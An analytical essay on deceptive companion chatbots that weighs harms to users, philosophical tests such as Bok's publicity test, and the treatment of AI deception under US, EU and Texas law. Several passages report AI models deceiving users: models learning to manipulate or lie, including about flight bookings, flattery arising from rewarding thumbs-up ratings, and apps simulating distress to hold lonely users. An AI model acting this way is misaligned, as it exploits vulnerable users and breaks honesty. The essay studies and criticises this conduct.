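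In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Hale and Summerfield (2025) report randomised trials with 3,534 people that adjusted the internal activity of AI models to make their behaviour more or less relationship-seeking. Over four weeks, participants' desire to keep using the relationship-seeking models became disconnected from how much they enjoyed them, which can be a sign of dependence. The four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health. Their beliefs about whether AI is conscious also shifted, which suggests that talking to a chatbot can change what people believe about its mind. This makes the effects of those beliefs harder to isolate.

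Surveys can show how many people such effects might reach. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup couldn't tell whether loneliness led them to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

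### Comfort now, dependence later

A chatbot can comfort someone and make them dependent at the same time. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported both less loneliness and more problematic use. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion users, wrote, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", explaining that there seemed to be no one else.

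Measuring people before and after a chat can miss long-term harm. Suppose a man's loneliness score falls from 40 to 33 when he talks to a companion app in January. He gradually sees less of his friends, so his score before a chat rises by one point a month. By September, it is 48 before a chat and 41 afterwards. Each chat still lowers his score by seven points, but he is now lonelier after a chat than he was before the first one.

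Dependence isn't always bad, since people also depend on friends and hearing aids, but it is worse when a company can change or withdraw what they depend on at any time. De Freitas reports that after Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, users' Reddit posts became sadder and showed more signs of poor mental health. In a survey, Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. A user who believes her companion loves her may find such a change especially painful, even if that belief made earlier conversations more comforting.

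De Freitas suggests that designers keep what makes attachment beneficial, such as steady availability and empathic replies, and remove the distress that systems simulate when users leave. He thinks this distress appeals to people's wish to care for others, so a user who logs off feels that she is abandoning someone as well as giving up a source of comfort. If he is right, a company could remove some of the most harmful messages while preserving most of the comfort users get.

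### A million users

None of these studies shows how many users a false belief helps or harms, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a chatbot tells a million users that it misses them. Of these, 900,000 gain one unit of wellbeing each, 10,000 withdraw from their friends and lose 50 units each, and the other 90,000 are unaffected. The gains total 900,000 units and the losses 500,000, for a net gain of 400,000.

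The company can't justify the deceptive message by showing that it does more good than harm if a more honest design would do better. Suppose the company regularly reminded users that the character has no feelings. The reminders would spoil some of the pleasure, cutting the gains by 30%, to 630,000. They would also stop many people from rearranging their lives around the chatbot, cutting the losses by 80%, to 100,000. The net gain would rise from 400,000 to 530,000, so even someone who cares only about the total should prefer the reminders.

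This argument depends on how well the reminders work. If they cut the gains by 30%, they must cut the losses by more than 54% to produce a higher total than the deception. If they cut the losses by only 40%, the net gain is 330,000, and someone who looks only at the total should prefer the deception.

### Who bears the loss?

The total would also be 400,000 if every user gained 0.4 units and nobody lost anything. Most people would think that a much better outcome.

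The total also doesn't show which users lose. Suppose 50,000 of the million users are socially isolated, and they make up 8,000 of the 10,000 who withdraw from their friends. An isolated user then has a 16% chance of a serious loss, compared with about 0.2% for other users. Even if all the other isolated users gain a unit, isolated users lose about seven units each on average, while everyone else gains about 0.8. The company could truthfully report that its average user benefits, even though the isolated users it advertises to are worse off on average.

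One response is to give extra weight to people who are badly off, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Priority View. In a rough version, if the users who lose are already among the worst off, each unit they lose counts double.

| | Deception | Reminders that cut losses by 80% | Reminders that cut losses by 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gains | 900,000 | 630,000 | 630,000 |
| Losses | 500,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
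| Net gain | 400,000 | 530,000 | 330,000 |
| Net gain if losses count double | −100,000 | 430,000 | 30,000 |

The less effective reminders now do better than the deception, as they would at any weight above 1.35, so a modest concern for the worst off is enough to change the verdict. But we can't work out the right weight from these numbers.

Under a stricter version, drawing on John Rawls's theory of justice, only the position of the worst off matters. The less effective reminders are then better than the deception if they reduce each person's loss from 50 units to 30. If they instead leave 6,000 people losing 50 units and spare the other 4,000 completely, the reminders and the deception rank equally, because the worst-off people lose 50 units either way. It seems wrong to give no weight to the benefit to the 4,000.

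Others deny that many small benefits can add up to outweigh a large harm. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon imagines a man called Jones at a television station, trapped under fallen equipment that is giving him painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks we should free him, however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose nearly as much from the interruption as Jones would from waiting. By the same reasoning, the small pleasures of 900,000 users can't justify a loss of 50 units for even one user.

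A rule against every deception that harms some users may rule out too much. Cities run buses even though a bus will eventually kill someone, and most people accept this because everyone benefits and faces only a small risk. A company could make the same argument about its users. If each user starts with a 90% chance of gaining one unit and a 1% chance of losing 50, each gains 0.4 units on average. But this argument assumes that all users face the same risk, and isolated users face a greater one. People also know that roads are dangerous, whereas a user who thinks that the chatbot misses her doesn't know what she is risking.

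The company could instead turn off the message for anyone who seems isolated, but it would need to identify those users. The manipulative model that Williams and colleagues trained could pick out such users, so detection may be feasible, but a company could use the same information to exploit them. In exploratory analyses, Fang and colleagues found more dependence among older participants and previous users of companion chatbots, and more loneliness among people who tend to avoid their emotions. A company that protected only teenagers would miss these people. Reminders for everyone would protect vulnerable users the company fails to identify, but would also reduce the pleasure of users who were never at risk.

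### Bok's publicity test

Bok's *Lying* offers a way to judge a lie without adding up gains and losses. Fullinwider's *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* describes the steps. Someone tempted to lie first asks whether there is a truthful alternative. She then considers the lie's good and bad results, the arguments on each side, her relationship to the person she would deceive, and the effect on truth-telling in general. Finally, she asks how other reasonable people would judge her reasons, and consults some if she can, including people whose outlook and experience differ from her own. The lie is justified only if a reasonable public that knew about it would accept it.

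Bok wants a public test because liars justify their lies too easily, while the people they deceive rarely think the lies were justified. One of her examples is a recruiter who makes up unflattering rumours about job candidates and judges the candidates by how their referees react. The recruiter is proud of her method, but has never imagined losing a promotion because someone invented a rumour about her.

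Suppose the company applies this test to "I missed you". The message fails if asking a user about her sister's operation would comfort her just as much. If no truthful message would comfort her as much, the company should explain its reasons for using "I missed you" to a group that includes isolated users, their relatives and people whose friends have withdrawn from them. It couldn't just say that most users like the message, because the group would ask about the 10,000 users it harms.

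Bok's test asks for the judgment of reasonable people who have considered both positions. It doesn't use a vote, which the 900,000 would easily win, or give the people who lose a veto, since a rule that let anyone veto a deception would probably forbid surprise parties too. The result depends heavily on what "reasonable" means, and a company could easily imagine a public that agrees with it. Fullinwider admits that people often have to rely on imagination because they can't consult anyone beforehand, but a company that spends months developing a chatbot has time to consult people.

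Some deceptions still work after they are made public. Police can announce that they use unmarked cars, and drivers can accept this without knowing which cars they are. But if a company clearly told users that its AI's "I missed you" is always false, few would still believe the message, so defending the deception openly would mostly stop it from working.

### Consent, disclosure and placebos

Deceiving people who consented in advance sometimes does not wrong them. Volunteers in a drug trial agree that they may be given a placebo without being told. They know what they might be mistaken about, and they can refuse to take part or leave. A companion app could likewise ask, "Would you like a character that talks as if it had feelings, although it has none?" If a user understands this and says yes, the company does not wrong her by having the character say that it missed her.

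A user's consent to talk with a fictional character may not last. If talking to an AI can change people's beliefs about whether it is conscious, a user who knows at first that the character is fictional may later take it literally, so the company should remind her. She hasn't consented at all if the company disclosed the fiction only in terms of service she never read.

Some people with dementia can't give informed consent. A woman could say while she is well that she would like a robot pet if she ever develops dementia. If she never said so, her daughter might decide for her, but the justification would be the mother's interests instead of her consent. Staff should also watch how she reacts, because a robot she once thought she would enjoy might frighten her.

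Consent also doesn't prevent harm. Some users would probably withdraw from their friends even after repeated reminders. The company would no longer be deceiving them, but it could still have reason to help them or change the product.

Medicine faced a similar problem with placebos. A doctor who presents a sugar pill as a drug deceives the patient, usually to help her. The American Medical Association's policy, which *Psycho-Neuro-Endocrine-Immunological Basis of the Placebo Effect* quotes, allows doctors to use placebos only if "the patient is informed and accepts its use". Informing patients doesn't necessarily ruin the effect, as many people assumed it would. In *Placebos without Deception*, a trial with people who had irritable bowel syndrome, patients who knew they were taking a placebo improved significantly more than patients who got no treatment but had similar contact with staff.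 The researchers had given them a persuasive explanation of why placebos might help.

Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues (2025) combined 60 randomised trials of such open placebos, with 4,648 people, in *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes*. The average standardised effect was 0.35. It was 0.39 for self-reported outcomes but only 0.09 for objective measures, which could be due to chance. Trials with a persuasive explanation averaged 0.38, compared with 0.11 for those without one, though this difference could also be due to chance.

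These results suggest that users can still feel comforted when a company is honest with them, and that the company's wording may matter. "I'm a program and I don't have feelings, but many people feel better after talking to me" might preserve more of the benefit than a bare warning would. The company would need evidence that many people do feel better.

The comparison with placebos has limits. Most of the trials compared an open placebo with no treatment, so they don't show how much benefit patients lose when a doctor tells them the truth. *Counterconditioning as Treatment to Reduce Nocebo Effects in Persistent Physical Symptoms* says that open placebos worked as well as concealed ones in some studies, but doesn't say that they generally do. Also, people who take a placebo usually want their symptoms to improve, which an open placebo may achieve, but a lonely user may want somebody to miss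 her, which an honest chatbot can't offer.

Patients may mind medical deception less than doctors expect. *Open-Label Placebo Treatment* describes a Swiss survey in which patients tended to find placebo treatments more acceptable than doctors did. The survey is relevant to Bok's test because it reports the views of people whom doctors might deceive. But patients who approve of placebos in a survey might still object if they found out that their own doctor had been giving them one.

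### Trust among people who don't use the app

Deceiving patients can also affect people who never took a placebo. *Lay perspectives of the open-label placebo rationale* warns that deception may damage trust in clinicians and lead people to disengage from healthcare. A woman who hears that her neighbour's doctor prescribed him sugar pills may doubt her own prescription, even though it is genuine.

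Damage to trust is a large part of Bok's case against lying. WWURA's *Lying*, a review of her book, quotes her warning that "when this trust shatters or wears away, institutions collapse". Like Kant, she objects that liars rely on a trust that their lies weaken. A chatbot that falsely claims to have feelings may similarly make people less willing to believe other chatbots.

Even a tiny effect on each person could matter. Suppose ten million people who have never used the app hear about the deception, trust useful AI systems a little less, and lose 0.05 units each as a result. Their total loss of 500,000 units would turn the deception's net gain of 400,000 into a net loss of 100,000. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for companion chatbots. Some of the distrust would also be useful, since people should doubt a chatbot that says it loves them.

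The harm comes when people stop believing systems that give accurate information. A man who has read about clingy companion apps might ignore a hospital chatbot's correct advice to see a doctor that day. The companion company would probably leave him out of its estimate of the harm because he was never a customer.

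## Does the law ask what developers intended or what happened to users?

The man who ignored the hospital chatbot probably couldn't sue the companion company. People who lose money because of a lie can often sue for deceit, but only if they relied on the lie, and he never used the app. A woman who subscribed because she thought the chatbot missed her has a better case. A court would want to know what the company's staff believed when they wrote the message, but a consumer regulator could act against the company without finding that out.

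### Deceit and negligent misrepresentation

In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the leading English case on deceit, a tram company's directors told investors that the company had the right to use steam power. It needed official consent, which the directors took for granted. The authorities refused consent for most of the route, the company failed, and an investor sued. The House of Lords decided that the directors had not committed deceit, because they honestly believed what they said, even if they were careless. To be liable, a person must make a false statement while knowing that it is false, not believing it, or not caring whether it is true. Lord Herschell added that motive makes no difference, so someone who lies is liable even if he didn't mean to cheat or injure anyone.

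American courts apply a similar rule. The person suing must also show that the speaker meant her to rely on the statement, that she reasonably did so, and that she suffered a loss as a result.

Staff at the exploitative company knew the chatbot felt nothing but wanted users to believe it had feelings. A company that told the same lie to help people sleep would have no better defence. Lawyers for either company would probably argue that a character's greeting is fiction, not a statement of fact. The careless company has a simpler defence, because its writer wasn't trying to make anyone believe anything.

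Another claim, negligent misrepresentation, covers some careless statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. A tribunal in British Columbia found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded him about C$650 in damages. He didn't have to show that anyone at the airline wanted to mislead him. The tribunal also rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

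This claim fits a chatbot that quotes a wrong fare better than one that tells a user "I missed you". American courts generally limit it to financial losses from information used in business dealings. A lonely user might at best recover her subscription fees, but not damages for having stopped seeing her friends.

Intent can also increase a victim's damages. In England, someone who commits deceit must pay for all the losses it directly causes, even unforeseeable ones, while someone who was merely negligent pays only for foreseeable kinds of loss. Kant similarly held that a householder who lies is responsible for unforeseen consequences, while one who tells the truth is not. American juries can add punitive damages for deceit, but normally not for ordinary carelessness.

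### What is likely to mislead a consumer

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices in the United States. The FTC explained in a 1983 policy statement that deception requires a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers. The FTC considers how a reasonable consumer would understand the company's conduct and whether that conduct is likely to affect what people buy or do. If a company aims a message at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

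Under this test, the exploitative and careless companies get the same result, because their users read the same message. If both advertised to lonely people, showing that most adults take "I missed you" as fiction wouldn't help either company. The FTC would ask how a reasonable lonely person takes it, and whether she would still subscribe if she knew the truth.

The FTC doesn't have to show that a practice deceived any particular consumer, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, calls it "well settled" that motive is irrelevant to liability for deception. The test is therefore whether a practice is likely to mislead people in a way that matters to their choices, and it doesn't require proof of a later harm such as increased loneliness.

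Unfairness is a separate charge that does require harm. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. The imaginary chatbot whose message did more good than harm across a million users might therefore not be unfair, but it could still be deceptive.

### When a customer does the deceiving

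A company's knowledge matters more when it supplies a tool that others use to deceive people. Rytr sells an AI writing assistant whose features included generating customer reviews. In 2024, the FTC accused it of unfairness and of giving its subscribers the means to deceive consumers. Rytr settled, and the order banned it from offering a service for generating reviews.

The FTC set the order aside on 22 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners listed three situations in which a supplier may be liable for a customer's deception:

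1. The supplier provides the deceptive marketing material itself.
2. The product is inherently deceptive.
3. The supplier "knows, or has reason to know" that the customer will use the product to break the law.

The commissioners decided that Rytr fitted none of them. It hadn't written deceptive marketing material, and its tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit. Some subscribers had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, but the original complaint didn't allege that anyone had published them, or that Rytr knew or should have known that anyone was using them to deceive people. The commissioners also found that the complaint didn't adequately allege likely injury to consumers, so the unfairness charge failed too.

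Politics as well as law influenced the decision. The White House had told the FTC to review old orders that burdened AI innovation. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against the Rytr settlement in 2024, when a different majority thought the same complaint was sufficient.

If the reasoning holds, developers and deployers face different standards. Suppose a developer licenses a general-purpose model to a companion app, and the app's operator instructs the model to tell users that it misses them. The FTC could act against the operator without showing what the operator knew. To act against the developer as a supplier, it would probably have to show that the developer knew, or had reason to know, how the operator would use the model. Reason to know is still much easier to prove than intent. For example, a developer that had received a hundred complaints about the app would struggle to deny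 that it had reason to know about the operator's use of the model.

### Steering an AI system on purpose

In July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a new theory of deception by AI companies. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) concerns companies that steer a system's outputs away from what consumers would expect without making this clear. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) quotes one of the FTC's examples, a developer that secretly trains a model to answer factual questions in a way that corrects supposed "historical injustices". In another, a company alters its outputs to comply with Colorado's AI law, which the FTC thinks pushes companies to avoid answers that could lead to disparate impacts. The FTC says such steering may be deceptive even if a company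 does it to obey a state law.

The proposal separates intention from motive. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) explains that the FTC is concerned with intentional steering through a system's design. A false answer that results from technical limits (a hallucination) isn't by itself deceptive, although a company may break the law by misstating how often its system hallucinates. But if a company steers on purpose, its motive is no defence, whether that is profit, political influence or avoiding legal trouble in Colorado.

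The ordinary test for deception doesn't require intent, so the exemption for unintended errors is probably based on what consumers expect. People who know that chatbots sometimes make mistakes aren't misled about the product when it makes one. By that reasoning, a company could still be liable if its model learned by accident to mislead users in a way they had no reason to expect. The proposal leaves such cases unclear. For example, OpenAI chose to reward thumbs-up ratings for GPT-4o but says it didn't intend the flattery that followed.

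The FTC's examples are mostly about politics, but the principle could apply to companion apps. Stanford Law School's *When (or How) Principles Can Become Law* (2026) interprets the proposal as covering steering for profit. If a company advertised a caring friend and trained it to keep people chatting past their bedtime, users could argue the company had hidden the system's real objective.

Critics doubt that the FTC knows what consumers expect. The FTC relied partly on a report that people accept AI answers unchecked more than 90% of the time. Sayyed objects that this shows people rely on the answers, but doesn't show what they believe about how companies train their models. He also thinks that slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are too vague to count as promises of accuracy, and that the FTC needs surveys or similar evidence for each company's claims. Finally, he finds the proposal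 selective because undisclosed safety rules can also override a user's objective, yet the FTC exempts some safety limits without explaining why consumers would expect those and not others.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation object to the proposal mainly on free speech grounds (*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier*, 2026). They compare it to a rule requiring newspapers to either change their editorial practices or print a prominent warning that they put ideology before accuracy. They think the FTC may punish false claims about what a product can do, but may not judge the content of a product that consists of speech. They would prefer to make companies disclose facts, such as the standing instructions (system prompts) they give their chatbots. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance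 with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center rejects the idea that removing bias from a system makes it less accurate or deceives anyone.

Some critics, including Sayyed, accept that a company can deceive people while obeying a state law. The three civil-liberties groups agree that complying with state law is no defence to breaking a federal one. But Sayyed and the groups disagree with the FTC's further claim that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's. Sayyed argues that a company can obey both by following the state's rules and telling users that it does. The FTC also offers disclosure as a solution, though according to the Stanford article, consumers may not read or understand the notices.

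The Federal Register still listed the FTC statement as a proposal at the end of August 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since. Even a final version would only describe how the FTC interprets existing law, and courts could disagree.

### "The objective, or the effect" in Europe

The European Union's AI Act considers both intent and effects. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It bans them if they have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour and if significant harm follows or is reasonably likely. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

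The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) break this into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
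4. Their changed behaviour causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission says that intent "is not a necessary requirement" for the third condition, and it takes a similar view of the second. AI systems may learn to manipulate people from their training data or from raters' feedback, or learn to deceive "simply because this increases their performance" on the task. The Commission would apply the ban in both cases, even if no human intended the result. This standard is very close to functional deception, and it covers models like the one that learned to lie about flight bookings.

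The Commission counts the system's own "implicit objectives" as well as objectives that a provider or deployer pursues. A regulator therefore doesn't have to decide whose intention was behind a message before acting on it.

The word "purposefully" could make the ban narrower than this suggests. The Commission's guidelines apply it only to manipulative techniques and treat deceptive ones as a separate category. But a company could argue that "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" means purposefully deceptive too, which is at least as natural a reading. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also accepts that the bans should be interpreted narrowly because they carry the Act's heaviest fines.

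Even on the Commission's reading, the ban shouldn't apply to a system whose manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental", as long as the provider took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. Under the guidelines, a system that incidentally hallucinates false information may also fall outside the ban, particularly if the provider has told users about its limits and added safeguards, and if the system isn't intended or used for sensitive purposes such as health, education or elections.

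The requirement of significant harm probably excludes more cases than the word "purposefully". The Commission tells authorities to consider how severe, widespread and lasting the harm is, and how vulnerable the people are. One of its examples is a companion app that uses humanlike features and emotional cues to make users dependent on it, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. Another is a wellbeing chatbot that pushes people into excessive exercise without rest or water. The ban applies to the chatbot, even though its provider wanted users to be healthy, if the provider should have expected some of them to follow this advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and took no suitable precautions.

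A neighbouring ban in the Act, Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. The Commission thinks loneliness alone doesn't qualify, because anyone can experience it. A company that exploits lonely adults may still break Article 5(1)(a), but the authorities would have to show that it used one of the listed techniques.

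Suppose 300 users at each of the two companies, the exploitative one and the careless one, had gradually stopped seeing their friends. Regulators would ask whether that harm was significant, whether the message caused it, and whether the company could reasonably have foreseen and prevented it. The careless company couldn't avoid liability by proving that nobody meant to mislead anyone. But if users had lost only a small monthly fee, even the exploitative company would probably avoid liability, whatever it had intended. The Commission's effect test therefore resembles negligence more than strict liability for whatever happens to users.

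Providers and deployers that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Intent matters again when authorities set the fine, because Article 99 requires them to consider whether the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

### Texas requires an aim

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, is much narrower and has no equivalent of "or the effect". It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage a person to" harm themselves physically, harm someone else or commit a crime.

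The Act would not apply to the wellbeing chatbot in the European example unless someone had aimed to cause the harm. It also would not normally apply to a model that learned to encourage drug-taking because some users rewarded it, if its developer did not want that. In the Act's slightly odd wording, it is the "manner" that aims, so a prosecutor might try to argue that the system's own aim is enough. Courts seem more likely to look for the aim of the person who developed or deployed it.

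The Act also doesn't cover some deliberate deception. The exploitative company set out to fool lonely people for money, but it didn't want them to injure themselves or commit crimes, so this provision wouldn't stop it.

The Act forbids developing or deploying a system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. It adds that "a disparate impact is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate". Texas has rejected, for AI, the kind of rule that Simon wants to copy for deception. Unequal results can still be evidence of intent, but the state needs other evidence as well.

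Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. He can demand information about a system's purpose, training data and known limitations, which could help prove the company's aim. But he must give the company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. A company that deliberately built a chatbot to encourage self-harm could therefore avoid a penalty under this Act if it corrected the problem in time and gave the required assurances. If it didn't, it could face a penalty of up to $200,000 for a violation that can't be fixed, and more for each day a violation continues.

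Texas also has an older consumer law, the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which treats intent differently. A buyer can sue a company for claiming that a product has characteristics it lacks, without proving that it knew the claim was false. If the company did know, she can also recover for mental anguish, and the jury can award up to three times her economic loss. If it acted intentionally, the jury can award up to three times both amounts. Suppose a woman spent $200 on a chatbot that falsely claimed to love her, and a jury valued her anguish at $5,000. She could recover $200 if the company didn't know the claim was false, up to $5,600 if it knew, and up to $15,600 if it acted intentionally. To recover anything, she would still have to persuade the court that the claim was more than fiction.

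### The suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general sued in October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. States can often prove this kind of claim by comparing what a company said with what it sold, without showing that anyone meant to mislead the public. The states also allege that ChatGPT encouraged users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

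A company's knowledge can still affect how much it pays. Under Florida's general consumer-protection statute, for example, a court can order a company to stop a deceptive practice without finding that it acted wilfully, but it can impose the ordinary civil penalty only if the company did act wilfully. Under the statute, a company acts wilfully if it knew *or should have known* that its conduct was deceptive.

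The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, who sued in 2025, made several claims that require different proof. For strict product liability, they must show that ChatGPT was defective, but not that OpenAI was at fault. For negligence, they must show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. To award punitive damages, a California jury would need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

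### Intent for punishment, effects for prevention?

These rules suggest that legal tests tend to focus on effects when their purpose is to prevent harm and on intent when their purpose is to punish.

| Rule | What the company must have intended or known | What must happen to people | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No intent needed, on the Commission's reading | Distorted decisions and significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of them | Ban, with fines up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
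| Texas AI Act, manipulation | An intentional aim to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime | Nothing | 60 days to fix it, then court orders and penalties |
| Texas consumer law, false claims about a product | Nothing for basic damages | Loss to the buyer | Damages, which rise with knowledge or intent |
| FTC, deception | Nothing | A likely mistake that matters to consumers' choices | Order to stop |
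| FTC, unfairness | Nothing | Actual or likely substantial injury that benefits don't outweigh | Order to stop |
| FTC, supplying the means to deceive | Often, that it knew or had reason to know | A likely deception by the customer | Order to stop |
| Deceit | Knew the statement was false, or didn't care, and wanted people to rely on it | Loss through relying on it | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages |
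| Negligent misrepresentation | Failure to take reasonable care | Loss through relying on it, usually financial | Compensation |

The FTC's powers fit the pattern well. It can order a company to stop a deceptive practice without proving that the company knew anything. To win refunds for consumers after such an order, it must show that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest or fraudulent. To fine a company that was not already under an order, it normally has to prove that the company had some form of knowledge, such as knowing that the FTC had already ruled the practice deceptive. Texas's older consumer law and the rules on punitive damages also fit the pattern.

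The newer AI laws fit this pattern less well. Europe can impose very large fines on a company that meant no harm, though intent may affect the amount. Texas's AI Act requires intent even for a court order that would only stop the conduct. If a model in Texas learned to encourage self-harm without its developer intending it, the attorney general would need other laws to stop it. Oregon's rule on engagement rewards also depends on the company's aim, though the rule is meant to protect children.

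The pattern also leaves out compensation, which can depend on intent, carelessness or neither. And the law often requires something weaker than intent. A company may face a higher penalty because it knew, or should have known, that it was misleading people, even if it would have preferred them to understand.

Once the careless company has read its users' letters, it may owe much more for the same three words, because it knows more even though its product hasn't changed.

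## When should intent count for more than effects, and when for less?

The careless company misled people without meaning to, but a company can also try to deceive people and fail. Whether intent or effects should count for more in such cases depends partly on whether someone is judging the company or deciding what to do about its product.

### Attempts that fail

Suppose a popular video explains how companion apps work just before the exploitative company launches its chatbot. All 10,000 users recognise "I missed you" as a script, enjoy it as fiction and pay only for what they know they are getting. Most people would still think badly of the staff, much as they would of a burglar who finds the safe empty. English criminal law can punish such an attempt, because under the Fraud Act 2006 someone who dishonestly makes a false statement to gain money can be guilty even if nobody believes it.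 A customer who sues for deceit, however, must show that she relied on the statement.

Someone who judges deception by its effects can reply that the attempt was wrong because of its expected effects. On the day of the launch, the staff had good reason to think about 2,000 people would believe the message. This reply explains why most failed attempts are wrong. But suppose two companies each expect a message to mislead 1% of their users. One is counting on that 1%, while the other has tried hard to find a wording that misleads nobody. If neither message fools anyone, only the first company has attempted a deception, and its staff deserve more blame. But neither company owes its users compensation, and even the first could keep its message if new users were as well informed as current users.

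### Accidents and misuse by others

A character in a sleep app tells users, "I'll keep watch while you sleep." The developer tests the line carefully, and nobody takes it literally. A year later, another firm launches a burglar alarm with the same name as the app. A user confuses the two, leaves her door unlocked and loses her jewellery to a thief. Blaming the developer for her loss would make blame depend on luck.

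The developer's excuse here is that it couldn't have foreseen the burglary, not that it meant well. Good intentions wouldn't excuse it if it had read messages from users who thought the app was guarding their homes. Intent matters more if the company lied. English courts make liars pay even for unforeseeable losses, which seems fair because a liar had no right to create the false belief. The user loses the same jewellery either way, which is a good argument for insurance or a no-fault compensation fund, but not for blaming an honest developer.

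Intent should count for more when other people misuse a product. Suppose 50 million people use a general-purpose writing model, and 5,000 of them use it to write fraudulent love letters, each cheating one victim out of $10,000. The fraud totals $50 million. Another developer has only 20,000 customers, but 200 of them are fraudsters because it advertises on forums where they trade tips. They take $2 million. Judged by total harm, the first developer looks 25 times worse, mainly because its product is so popular with honest people. But the second developer's business is wrong because it seeks out fraudsters as customers. The FTC drew a similar line in the Rytr order, though it considered what a supplier knew or had reason to know rather than what it wanted.

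But a developer can disapprove of fraud without doing anything to prevent it. If the popular model's developer could spend $1 million on checks that would prevent a fifth of the fraud, saving victims $10 million, it should do so however innocent its aims are. Intent determines which developer is the fraudsters' accomplice, but not how much care the other developer should take.

### Betrayal by a confidant

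A companion app could invite a user to share her secrets, then pass them to advertisers. This is hidden state deception, because the app conceals an ability it has. Danaher thinks it can be worse than other corporate spying because it can amount to betrayal.

He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Avishai Margalit. A thin relation, such as buying something in a market, has a limited purpose, and its duties come mostly from a contract. A thick relation, such as friendship, rests on shared history, meaning and belonging, and the people in it owe each other loyalty. Someone betrays a thick relation by giving the other person good reason to reconsider what it meant, typically by serving a third party against her. Danaher's argument then goes roughly like this:

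1. Companies sell some robots as friends or carers, and users come to share a history with them.
2. Some relations between people and robots are therefore thick, and bring duties of loyalty.
3. A robot that hides an ability and uses it against its user breaks those duties.
4. Duties of loyalty are harder to override than the terms of a contract, so pointing to some wider benefit may not be enough to justify the deception.

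The manufacturer can't defend itself by saying that the robot owes it loyalty. Danaher considers the company an outsider, since the user is the one who shares her life with the robot.

The purpose of a hidden microphone matters a great deal, but companies should have to disclose recording whatever it is for. A microphone that listens for an old man falling over serves him, while one that listens for his shopping habits serves advertisers at his expense, which makes the concealment worse. In both cases, he doesn't know who can hear him, and a new owner could start selling recordings that were made for safety. A kind purpose also seldom explains why the company couldn't just tell the user about the microphone. Many of the people whom Rosero and colleagues surveyed apparently felt that purpose wasn't enough. Of the 161 who read about a robot secretly filming a guest, 38 offered one of the common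 justifications, such as deterring robbers or checking the cleaning, and 58 said that nothing could justify it.

A more basic objection is that nobody can have a thick relation with software. Margalit himself suggests at one point that only humans can have such relations. Danaher replies that a robot's behaviour can be enough to create one, and that people who dismiss all such relations as fake can't easily explain why spying by a robot companion is especially bad.

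A company that uses a chatbot's affection to collect users' secrets can be compared to a con artist. A woman whose fiancé wanted only her savings has lost more than money, even though he never loved her. His pretended affection made her lower her guard. The company wrongs its users in a similar way, whether or not the chatbot can be anyone's friend.

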